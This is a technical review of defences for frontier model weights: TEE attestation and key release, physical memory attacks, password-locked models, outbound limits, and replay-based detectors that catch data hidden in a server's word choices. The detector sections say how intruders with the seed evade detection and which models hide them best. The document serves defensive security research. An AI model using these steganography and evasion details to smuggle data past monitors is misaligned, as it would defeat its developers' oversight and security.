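All these messages pass through the host, the ordinary part of the machine, which an intruder may control. If the intruder forwards the genuine document but replaces the public key with their own, the check in step 3 fails because the hardware's signature covers the public key. If the signature covered only the measurement, the key service would send the intruder a data key they could decrypt.

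An intruder who replays an old document normally gains nothing, because they lack the matching private key. But if that key has leaked, they could use the document to obtain the data key unless the key service requires a fresh challenge.

### Confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to divide a physical machine into virtual machines. The hypervisor can normally read every virtual machine's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that in a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

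A large model's weights have to reach a graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the calculation. A confidential GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor and keeps other software out of its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, notes that the GPU also needs a confidential virtual machine on the host. The key service therefore has to check two signed reports, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU.

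Published accounts disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 does not encrypt them and says its successor, the B100, does, though no cloud offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as plain text on both generations, protected by access controls that limit which software can read them. Until NVIDIA settles the point, it seems safer to assume that the weights are unencrypted. The lack of encryption would make little difference against an intruder working through software, but it would help someone who could tap the memory itself.

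NVIDIA's design is also closed, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it would withstand attack, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* complains.

The performance penalty is becoming less of an objection. In its own benchmarks, NVIDIA reports up to 98 per cent of normal speed on its Blackwell generation, with encrypted links among as many as eight GPUs. For its newer Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which would suit models too large for eight GPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's technology.

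### Weights, prompts or both

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a system in which only a small program, the loader, sees the decrypted weights. Because not every accelerator supported confidential computing, the loader runs on a separate virtual machine. It passes the weights to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The rest of the inference software, which engineers change often, runs outside that machine. An intruder in that software could send requests to the loader but couldn't read the weights.

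Anthropic acknowledges two limits of the design. Anthropic's API server also decrypts each prompt, so customers' data is readable in two places. And Anthropic still relied on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, so the design doesn't fully protect the weights from those providers. Anthropic described the work as early and announced no product.

In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too complex for an iPhone, the user's phone does the job of the key service. It encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements match software in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Apple's own administrators can't read the request, because the servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging. To limit what an attacker could gain from compromising one server, the phone encrypts each request to a small group of servers and uses blind signatures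 to prove that the request is authorised without identifying the user.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

| System | Weights | User's data | Protected from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research design | Yes | Yes, except at the API server | Intruders in the rest of the inference software |
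| Apple's own servers | Against tampering; Apple's promises don't cover secrecy | Yes | Apple's staff, and intruders in the surrounding data-centre systems |
| Apple's system at Google | As above | Yes | Apple's staff, and privileged users of the host machine |
| NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | Yes | Yes | The hypervisor and the cloud operator's software |

The forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that one protected boundary can guard both model weights and users' prompts, since anyone trying to steal the weights would have to break the defences that protect the prompts. It estimates about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

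The same hardware can protect both model weights and user prompts, but the protection depends on who approves the software. If only the developer controls the list of approved software, the weights may be safe from the cloud provider, but users still have to trust the developer not to approve a version that records their prompts. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run independent key services.

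### The key service and its administrators

An intruder may be able to decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer whose AWS administrator account is compromised. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage and the master key that protects them, then adds their own account to the list of callers allowed to decrypt. They don't have to break any encryption, and every server continues to pass attestation.

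The risk depends on where the key service runs:

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Who might still get the key |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's service, in the developer's account | Ready-made support for attestation rules | The cloud provider, or anyone who can edit the rules |
| A machine that the developer runs | A compromised cloud account is not enough | The developer's administrators, or someone who exploits a mistake in its attestation checks |
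| Inside the TEE | The hardware creates the key there and it never leaves | Someone who breaks the TEE or gets a malicious program approved |

RAND's top two security levels effectively require a key service inside the TEE, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This setup is the hardest to run because some TEEs have no permanent storage. They lose the master key when they shut down, so the provider has to keep one running at all times.

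For its riskiest models, a provider can keep the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights. It should also log each key release and compare the log with its own operations. If 200 servers started today and each needed one key, the log should show 200 releases, and someone has to explain any extra ones.

A well-run key service also can't protect the weights if unencrypted copies exist elsewhere. Training usually produces unencrypted weights, and backups may preserve them. The provider can destroy those copies after encrypting the model, or train the model inside a TEE. Stolen encrypted weights are still a risk, because the thief can keep them and decrypt them if the key later leaks.

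### Two-person approval

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that no employee have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access gives a business reason to a coworker, who can grant access for a limited time. This prevents a dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's login, from getting access alone.

For weight keys, the rule has to cover reading the master key, changing the release policy, adding a measurement to the approved list, restoring a backup of the key and appointing approvers. An administrator who can appoint approvers without anyone else's approval can appoint a second account of their own and use it to approve their own requests.

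Software usually enforces the rule that only verified servers receive the key, so anyone who can change that software can switch the rule off. Splitting the key among several people avoids this. Suppose the master key is 41. The provider picks a random number, 12, and adds it to the key once, twice and three times to get 53, 65 and 77, then gives one result to each of three officers. The first and third officers' numbers differ by 24, which is twice the random number, so the random number is 12 and the key is 53 − 12 = 41. Any two officers can work out the key in this way. An officer who has only the 53 can't tell whether the key is 41 and the random number 12, or the key is 30 and the random number 23. Real schemes use remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

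Requiring two officers to combine their shares of the key suits rare events, such as restoring the key service after a failure. It would be impractical every time one of several hundred servers restarts. Whoever controls the machine on which the officers combine their shares sees the whole key.

### Why a hardware security module isn't enough

A hardware security module is a good place to combine the shares, because it uses the master key on request without releasing it. But if the module accepts requests from the inference system's service account, an intruder who takes over that account can send it the encrypted data key and get the decrypted key back. The intruder can then decrypt every weight, even though the master key never left the module and the log shows an authorised request. Limiting the decryption rate would slow a thief who wants many customers' API keys, but it does much less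 to protect weights, because one data key may decrypt the entire model.

The module should therefore release the data key only in a form that a verified server can decrypt. This requires checking the server's attestation and encrypting the data key to the public key in it. If an ordinary program in front of the module does this, an intruder in that program can skip the check and request the key from the module directly. The check has to run inside the module or in a TEE that the module itself verifies.

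### Approving updates and removing old versions

Every software update changes the measurement, so someone has to add the new value to the approved list. Anyone who can do this alone can approve a program that sends the weights elsewhere.

Reviewing the source code isn't enough, because an intruder in the build system can insert code after the review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties independently build the program from the same source code and compare the results. Matching results rule out tampering by a single compromised build system, but not by a compromised tool that all the parties use.

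In Anthropic's design, several engineers must review a program's code before a secure build server signs it, and the loader accepts any program with that signature. This lets engineers update the model's calculations without changing the loader or its measurement, but it also makes the build server's signing key another target for theft.

The provider must also remove old versions from the approved list. Suppose version 12 of a loader has a serious flaw, and the provider installs version 13 on every server but leaves version 12 approved as a fallback. An intruder who controls a host can start version 12, which still passes attestation, and use the flaw to read the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". A provider that wants a fallback should prepare one without the flaw.

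### Flaws in approved software and processors

Attestation shows which software a server started, but not whether that software has since been compromised. The NEAR AI attacker exploited software that belonged inside the protected area, so a measurement taken at launch would have looked the same before and after the break-in.

A small loader gives an intruder fewer flaws to find, but it still has to parse data and may depend on large outside libraries. Apple's servers handle incoming network data in a separate process, and Google keeps the keys in a separate confidential virtual machine. Such separation could stop a flaw in request handling from exposing the keys. It protects the weights less, because the process that runs the model must read them, so limits on outbound data are still necessary.

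The processor can be flawed too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The worst consequence is that a processor can appear to have current firmware when it isn't secure.

AMD's response to a reported flaw depends partly on whether it has promised to protect against that kind of attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw, since fixed by AMD, that let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected machine. When researchers showed that a hypervisor could still infer some activity from side effects such as timing, AMD's *SNPeek* classed those leaks as known and out of scope.

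### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device placed between a server's memory modules and their sockets. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a shared cause of two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the encryption with each write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that dropping this variation let Intel expand protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

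The equipment is cheap. Earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Battering RAM, a device developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

Intel responded in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) and in an earlier notice on the other two attacks. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to researchers who include members of the Battering RAM team.

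| Attack | Hardware affected | Access needed | Makers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Physical, to install the device | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | The same Intel servers; AMD SEV | Physical, to install the device | Intel: out of scope, though an integrity mode on some newer processors helps. AMD: no fix for physical memory aliasing |
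| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |

The most serious result for key release comes from Chuang and colleagues, who extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with a fully up-to-date security status. The key let them sign false statements about software running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer.

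If a key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief could buy a server, extract a key from its processor at home and use it to claim falsely to be running the approved loader. The physical security of the provider's data centres wouldn't matter. If the service instead accepts only the 10,000 processors the provider has installed, the thief must extract a key from one of those, which means getting past guards or corrupting an insider.

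Several proposals would let a server prove where it is or who owns it. Intel says owners can identify their machines by platform certificates. *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines the chip maker's signature with one from the data centre's operator. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every machine it uses at Google. For the most sensitive components, it also requires signatures rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a thief with only Intel's attestation key would fail the check.

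None of this stops a technician who has legitimate access to a listed machine. Apple goes further in checking its own hardware. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the inspection when the server arrives.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's top two security levels require a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude the 2025 attacks from the protection they claim for their processors, so a provider can't meet that requirement just by buying them. It has to supply the missing protection through its buildings, staff and hardware checks.

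### Models that need a secret input

A developer can also train a model to answer well only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The provider's server adds the password to each customer's prompt, but a thief who has only the weights gets poor answers.

The weakness of password-locked models is that their weights still contain the hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models to test whether evaluators could uncover hidden skills. Further training on a few high-quality examples, without the password, often restored the full ability. Training on one skill could also unlock others, even some behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning often recovered hidden skills when the trainers could only grade answers and had no examples for the model to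 copy.

A thief with the weights can do this training using examples from public data or the original model's API. It would cost very little compared with training a frontier model from scratch. Such a password might stop a thief who only knows how to run a model, but probably not the professional groups that RAND's higher levels are meant to resist.

A developer could instead scramble the weights. Suppose a tiny model multiplies the inputs 1, 0 and 3 by the weights 2, 5 and 9 and adds the results, which gives 29. If the developer stores the weights in the order 9, 2, 5, the same inputs give 24, and only a server that knows the secret order gets the right answer. This is closer to encryption and has the same weakness, because the server needs the secret order while it runs the model, so an intruder who can read its memory may find both the order and the weights. *CloakLM* proposes to obscure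 how weights are arranged in GPU memory, which could slow down someone who copies that memory without knowing the arrangement. Either kind of lock seems worth having only in addition to attested key release.

### Evidence for an auditor

Apple offers some precedents for outside checking. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools with which anyone can verify the software log, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple (2025) also published an assurance report on its process for preparing these servers, covering the year to 31 July 2025. A developer may not want to publish its inference software, but it can show an auditor equivalent evidence:

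| What the auditor has to establish | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| The encrypted copy is the only one | An inventory of every place the weights have been, including training systems and backups, with records of destruction |
| The key service refuses unverified servers | Live tests with an unapproved program, a program in debugging mode, an old challenge, a substituted public key and a GPU report from another machine |
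| No one person can release the key | The full list of accounts that can edit policies, approve software, restore keys or appoint approvers, and a failed attempt by one administrator to do each alone |
| The hardware module can't serve an unverified caller | A request sent directly to the module from a compromised test account, with the module's refusal |
| Approved software matches reviewed source | An independent build that produces the same measurement |
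| Flawed versions no longer work | The date of each security fix beside the date when the old measurement left the list, and a refused request from the old version |
| Only the provider's own machines qualify | A register of accepted processors checked against machines on the floor, and a refused request from a genuine processor that isn't on it |
| Nobody has altered the machines | Delivery inspections, tamper records, and logs of who opened each server and why |
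| Every key release has an explanation | Release logs that administrators can't edit, matched one by one with server starts |

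## Detecting weights as they leave an inference server

An intruder who can read the decrypted weights in an approved server's memory still has to copy about a terabyte (TB) out of the data centre. The provider can slow that copying or try to detect it.

### Limits on outbound data

A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the copying time follows directly from how fast data can leave:

| Permitted outbound rate | Time to copy 1 TB |
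|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

The limit has to apply to the whole data centre. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. That is 100 megabytes per server, which takes only 13 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second.

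Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic doesn't give the rates, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies. It calls the control experimental and expects the limits to fall over time until a thief would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed, even after compromising much of Anthropic's systems. To set the limits, its engineers had to find out how data was leaving, which Anthropic says has helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

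Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excluded states that target it specifically and insiders who can already access the systems that process the weights.

### The channel that has to stay open

A machine that only stores weights rarely needs to send anything, but an inference server has to answer customers. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a provider sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, an average of 93 megabits per second. Capping traffic below that rate would delay customers' answers, but an intruder who could fill all of it with weights would need only about a day to send 1 TB. (They write "1000Gb", but their copying time of one day only works with gigabytes.)

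One filter can catch the crudest attempts by looking for long strings of numbers in responses, and another can use a language model to flag improbable text. Neither works well against an intruder who hides data by choosing between words that fit equally well. For example, a summary could say that a contract "ends" or "expires" in May. Both versions look normal, but the choice can carry one bit of data.

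Replay verification can catch such word choices because the provider can run its own copy of the model and work out which word an uncompromised server would have produced.

### How a seed determines each token

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The server then picks a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. It generates the apparently random values for this choice from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same values.

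vLLM, for example, picks the token with the highest total of score and random offset:

token = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ / *T* + *g*ᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the offset that the seed produces for that token, and argmax selects the token with the highest total. *T* is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice more random. The offsets follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with the probability the model gave it.

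Suppose the summarising program has produced "The contract" and *T* is 1:

| Candidate | Logit | Offset from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ends" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "expires" | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| "terminates" | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

With this seed, an honest server has to output "expires", even though "ends" has the highest logit. An output of "ends" would look normal to a customer but suspicious to a verifier who has the model and the seed.

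Some other programs draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and use it to select a token from the list of probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues also provide a version of their check for this method.

### Replaying a response

Their system works as follows:

1. The API server records every prompt and response, along with the seed, the model version and the code version.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of these records.
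3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and response together, which gives the logits at every position.
4. It regenerates the offsets from the seed, works out the prescribed token at each position, and compares it with the token the customer received.
5. The security team investigates any significant discrepancies.

In step 3, the verification server reads the finished response instead of writing its own, because one different token early on would change the context for everything after it, and the two texts would soon have little in common. Reading also has higher throughput than writing, typically by 3 to 10 times according to Rinberg and colleagues, so checking a response takes much less compute than producing it.

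The provider can check a random sample of responses instead of every one. If 1 per cent of responses carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes stay the same however many responses the provider handles. The larger sample is probably closer to what a provider needs, because a single response rarely contains enough evidence.

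### Harmless mismatches

An honest server sometimes fails the comparison because computers round their calculations, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each addition rounds back down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on its type, the software and how many other requests it is handling, so two honest runs can produce slightly different logits.

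Usually the difference doesn't matter. In the example above, "expires" wins by 0.6, far more than rounding is likely to change. But if the offset for "ends" had been 0.69, the totals would have been 2.69 and 2.70, and an error of 0.02 could have reversed their order.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different responses, even though the server always picked the token with the highest logit. But Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of individual tokens were identical between provider and verifier. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, then mapped every point at which the responses could diverge. About 95 per cent of those points had only one continuation. On a Llama model they ran themselves, the figure was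 99.8 per cent.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove most of this noise on fixed hardware, and the provider could then treat any mismatch as a fault. But large providers often mix types of processor and software, so their verifiers have to tolerate some mismatches, and an intruder can try to hide among these.

### What the method takes on trust

Replay verification lets the provider distrust the inference server, but only by trusting several other systems.

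The verification server must report its verdicts correctly, and it is also a target because it needs the weights. It is easier to protect than an inference server because no customers are waiting for its output and it only has to report a verdict. The provider can therefore set a very low limit on its outbound traffic and run it on attested hardware. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest using several verification servers, each run by a different team.

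The logs must record every response exactly as the customer received it, or the verifier will check the wrong text. Every outgoing response must also match an incoming request, and the intruder must not be able to predict which records the verifier will pick.

The method covers only the text of responses. An intruder might instead encode data in their timing, for example, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending responses at a steady pace and padding their lengths.

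Their paper is inconsistent about the seed. The main threat model allows an outside attacker to choose it, but an appendix requires that the attacker can neither choose nor influence it. The stricter condition seems right for a provider, because someone who controls the seeds could send information through the choice of seed and every token would still pass the replay. The provider should therefore generate seeds on a trusted machine and not let customers set them.

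### How much an intruder could still send

Rinberg and colleagues count how many tokens the verifier would accept at each position, rather than trying to guess how an intruder would hide data. If the verifier would accept only one token, the intruder can't convey anything at that position. A choice between two tokens carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight carries at most three.

To decide what to accept, the verifier estimates how likely it is that rounding alone would have produced each token under the given seed. A token that is likely enough counts as safe. About 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from one model got the most suspicious score possible, so the verifier applies a second test to unlikely tokens. An unlikely token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's top choices by logit, and as dangerous if it ranks lower. In the main result the cut-off is rank 8, so a suspicious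 token can convey at most three bits. With no check, a token could convey about 16 bits, because the model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens.

The tests covered Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 500 prompts and responses of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut an intruder's exfiltration capacity to less than 0.5 per cent of the original, or under 0.08 bits per token if the original was 16 bits per token. A theft that would have taken about a day would then take more than 200 days.

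This figure is a worst case because it assumes the intruder can use every accepted token without anyone noticing a pattern. However, the largest of these models has 30 billion parameters, and frontier models are probably much bigger. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the result slightly. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an intruder more choice.

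The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10⁻² (one honest token in 100) in its abstract, but as 10⁻² per cent (one in 10,000) in its list of contributions. The second figure is probably correct, because the graphs show the rate in per cent.

Even if only one token in 10,000 is falsely flagged, a provider that checked a million responses of 300 tokens each would get about 30,000 false flags. Rinberg and colleagues leave each provider to decide how to combine flags and when to raise an alarm.

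### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each token is from the one the seed prescribes. Their score, Token-DiFR, is the gap between two totals:

score = (ℓ + *Tg*) for the prescribed token − (ℓ + *Tg*) for the token served

This is the earlier formula multiplied by *T*, which doesn't change the winner. In the example, the score is 0 if the server returns "expires", 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6 if it returns "ends", and 1.1 if it returns "terminates". The verifier caps very large scores so that a few can't dominate, then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest servers.

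The researchers tested Token-DiFR on three models, with about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. They mostly looked for servers that weren't using their advertised settings, such as one that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save money. Token-DiFR separated these servers from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because over 95 per cent of the tokens often matched the honest ones exactly and so provided no evidence.

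The method did worst on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest comparison group mixed two types of processor. In that case, it couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a simulated fault that made the server choose at random between the top two tokens 1 per cent of the time. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, the method detected both within a few thousand tokens. A provider therefore gains a lot by keeping a matching verifier for each type of server.

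Token-DiFR is harder to fool than a check that only measures how probable the served tokens were. Karvonen and colleagues defeated the simpler check by adjusting the temperature of a misconfigured model until its average score matched that of the correct configuration, but Token-DiFR still detected the change. Statistical tests of remote APIs, which don't use the seed, accept many more possible responses and so leave more room for hidden data.

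A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect a 4-bit model from two tokens. But it doesn't check how the server chose each token. A malicious server could output any text, run the real model over it and submit the correct internal values. Of the two methods, only the slower one is useful against an intruder who hides data in word choices.

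Neither method can distinguish theft from a bug. A fault at Anthropic once stopped its servers from choosing the most likely tokens, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and it went unnoticed for weeks. Replay could have exposed the fault much sooner, so providers have a reason to run it even if they are never attacked. Because an alarm could indicate either theft or a bug, the response should begin with steps that suit both, such as taking the server out of service and preserving its records.

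### Combining evidence from many responses

A patient intruder hides so little of the weights in each response that no single response looks unusual. The verifier then has to add up weak evidence over time, and a test repeated often enough will eventually raise a false alarm. If a daily test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 97 per cent.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a test that can run indefinitely with at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-authored the papers by Rinberg and Karvonen, so the three papers don't independently confirm one another.

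Between 41 and 87 per cent of honest responses contained a mismatch, depending on the model, so the test uses the gap between the two highest totals rather than simply counting responses with a mismatch. Mismatches made up roughly 10 to 40 per cent of honest tokens where that gap was smallest and less than 0.1 per cent where it was widest, so a mismatch despite a wide gap is much stronger evidence of tampering.

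For each response, the test records whether there was a mismatch at a gap of at least a certain size. It does this for seven sizes, starting from zero, and keeps a separate running score, or component, for each. Every component starts at 1, and each response multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often the event happens on an honest server. λ is the size of the bet that the event will happen more often than *q*, and it can't exceed 0.5/*q*.

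Suppose *q* is 0.05, which makes the maximum bet 10. Then:

- an event multiplies the component by 1 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.5
- a response without the event multiplies it by 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

On an honest server with exactly this event rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the component does not grow on average. If a compromised server triggers the event in three of five responses, the five responses together multiply the component by 10.5³ × 0.5², or about 289.

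The test rarely starts with the maximum bet. It estimates the current event rate *r* from earlier responses and sets

λ = (*r* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5/*q*. If *r* is 0.2, the bet is about 3.2, so an event multiplies the component by 4 and a non-event by 0.84. If *r* is no higher than *q*, the bet is zero and the component stays where it is. The test must choose each bet before it sees the next response, because otherwise it could always bet on the winning side.

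The alarm goes off when the average of the seven components reaches 200. A single component can trigger it alone by reaching 1,400.

The guarantee works in the same way as a limit on a gambler's chances: someone who starts with $1, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching $200, however long they play. That accounts for half of the permitted 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The other half covers the possibility that the estimates of *q* are too low.

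### What the guarantee depends on

The provider has to calibrate the test by estimating *q* when it knows the server is uncompromised. If an intruder is already there, the test will treat the intruder's mismatches as normal. The mix of prompts, the model, the hardware and the software must also stay the same after calibration. If a provider gains a large group of customers who write in another language, or updates its serving software, it may have to calibrate again.

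The amount of calibration data affects how quickly the test works. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated the rates from 125 honest responses. With so few, their formula gives even an event that never occurred an estimated rate of about 5.6 per cent. With 10,000 responses, that estimate would fall to about 0.07 per cent, and a single occurrence could then be much stronger evidence. A large provider can easily collect that many, so the published detection times could probably improve.

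The 1 per cent bound applies to one test, so a provider that runs a separate test for each of 10,000 servers could expect up to 100 false alarms over their lifetimes. Raising the alarm threshold from 200 to 2 million would keep the chance of any false alarm near the original level, provided that the calibration is sound for all the servers. Because the evidence multiplies, reaching the higher threshold would take only about 2.7 times as many responses if the components grow at a steady rate.

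### Detection with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of intruder on four models. One could see the model's logits but not the seed, so it couldn't tell which token would match the verifier's. The other also had the seed and changed a token only where the verifier would find a near-tie.

For an intruder without the seed, the table shows the median number of responses before the alarm. For an intruder with the seed, it shows the share of attacks that the test detected within 250 responses, at three rates of hidden data, measured in bits per token.

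| Model | Without the seed | With the seed, lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 responses | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 responses | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 responses | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 responses | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

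The test caught every attack made without the seed. Those attacks also sent more data, between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token, which partly explains why they were easier to catch.

The second and fourth models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Their honest mismatch rates were three to four times those of the other two models, perhaps because a small rounding difference can switch a token to another sub-network. An intruder with the seed could hide almost completely among these mismatches. The researchers don't claim that the design causes the higher rates, since four models are too few to separate its effect from those of differences in software and training.

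Honest servers never triggered the alarm in 1,000 trials per model. But every trial drew its 250 responses from the same pool of 250, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate runs. The servers also handled one request at a time. A busy server may be noisier, which would make an intruder harder to detect.

The researchers ran the same trials with the earlier classification by Rinberg and colleagues, which specifies no rule for combining flags, so they raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. This rule gave false alarms in 98 to 100 per cent of the honest trials and caught none of the attacks without the seed. Those attacks used only tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which the classifier can label suspicious but never dangerous. Honest sampling occasionally picks a token from further down, and rounding can then make it look dangerous.

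The comparison disadvantages the earlier method, which was never proposed for this use, but it helps to settle that method's false-positive rate. A false-alarm rate of 98.4 per cent on the Llama model implies that about four of the 250 honest responses contained a dangerous token. The 250 responses had about 52,000 tokens, so if each of the four contained one dangerous token, the false-positive rate was about 0.008 per cent, which is close to 0.01 per cent and far from 1 per cent.

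### Keeping the seed from the server

The results give providers a strong reason to keep the seed away from the inference server. This is difficult because the server normally picks the tokens itself and needs the random offsets to do so. A provider could move token selection to an isolated machine. Alternatively, Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a trusted system could hold a secret key and release the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one. They argue that this would add little computation compared with running the model, but it adds an exchange between machines for every token.

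Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that a seed would stay secret once an intruder fully controls the server. It seems prudent for a provider to plan around the results for an intruder who has the seed, and to treat secrecy as extra protection.

Withholding token probabilities also helps, because in these experiments the accomplice who received the responses needed the probabilities of the most likely tokens to recover the hidden data. Anthropic's API has no field for them, OpenAI doesn't list them among the features of GPT-5.6, and Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3 models. Withholding them blocks the tested methods, but an intruder could still use a slower code that the accomplice can read from the text alone.

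### Weights and small secrets

At 0.03 bits per token, roughly the highest rate that went completely undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the size of the secret makes an enormous difference:

| Secret | Size in bits | Tokens needed | Responses of 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 TB | 8 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 890 billion |
| A confidential document of 1,000 words | About 48,000 | 1.6 million | 5,300 |
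| A 256-bit key | 256 | 8,500 | 29 |

At about four bytes of text per token, a provider that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day produces 250 billion tokens a day. Getting the weights out would take nearly three years, even if every response went to the intruder's accomplice. A copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take about nine months.

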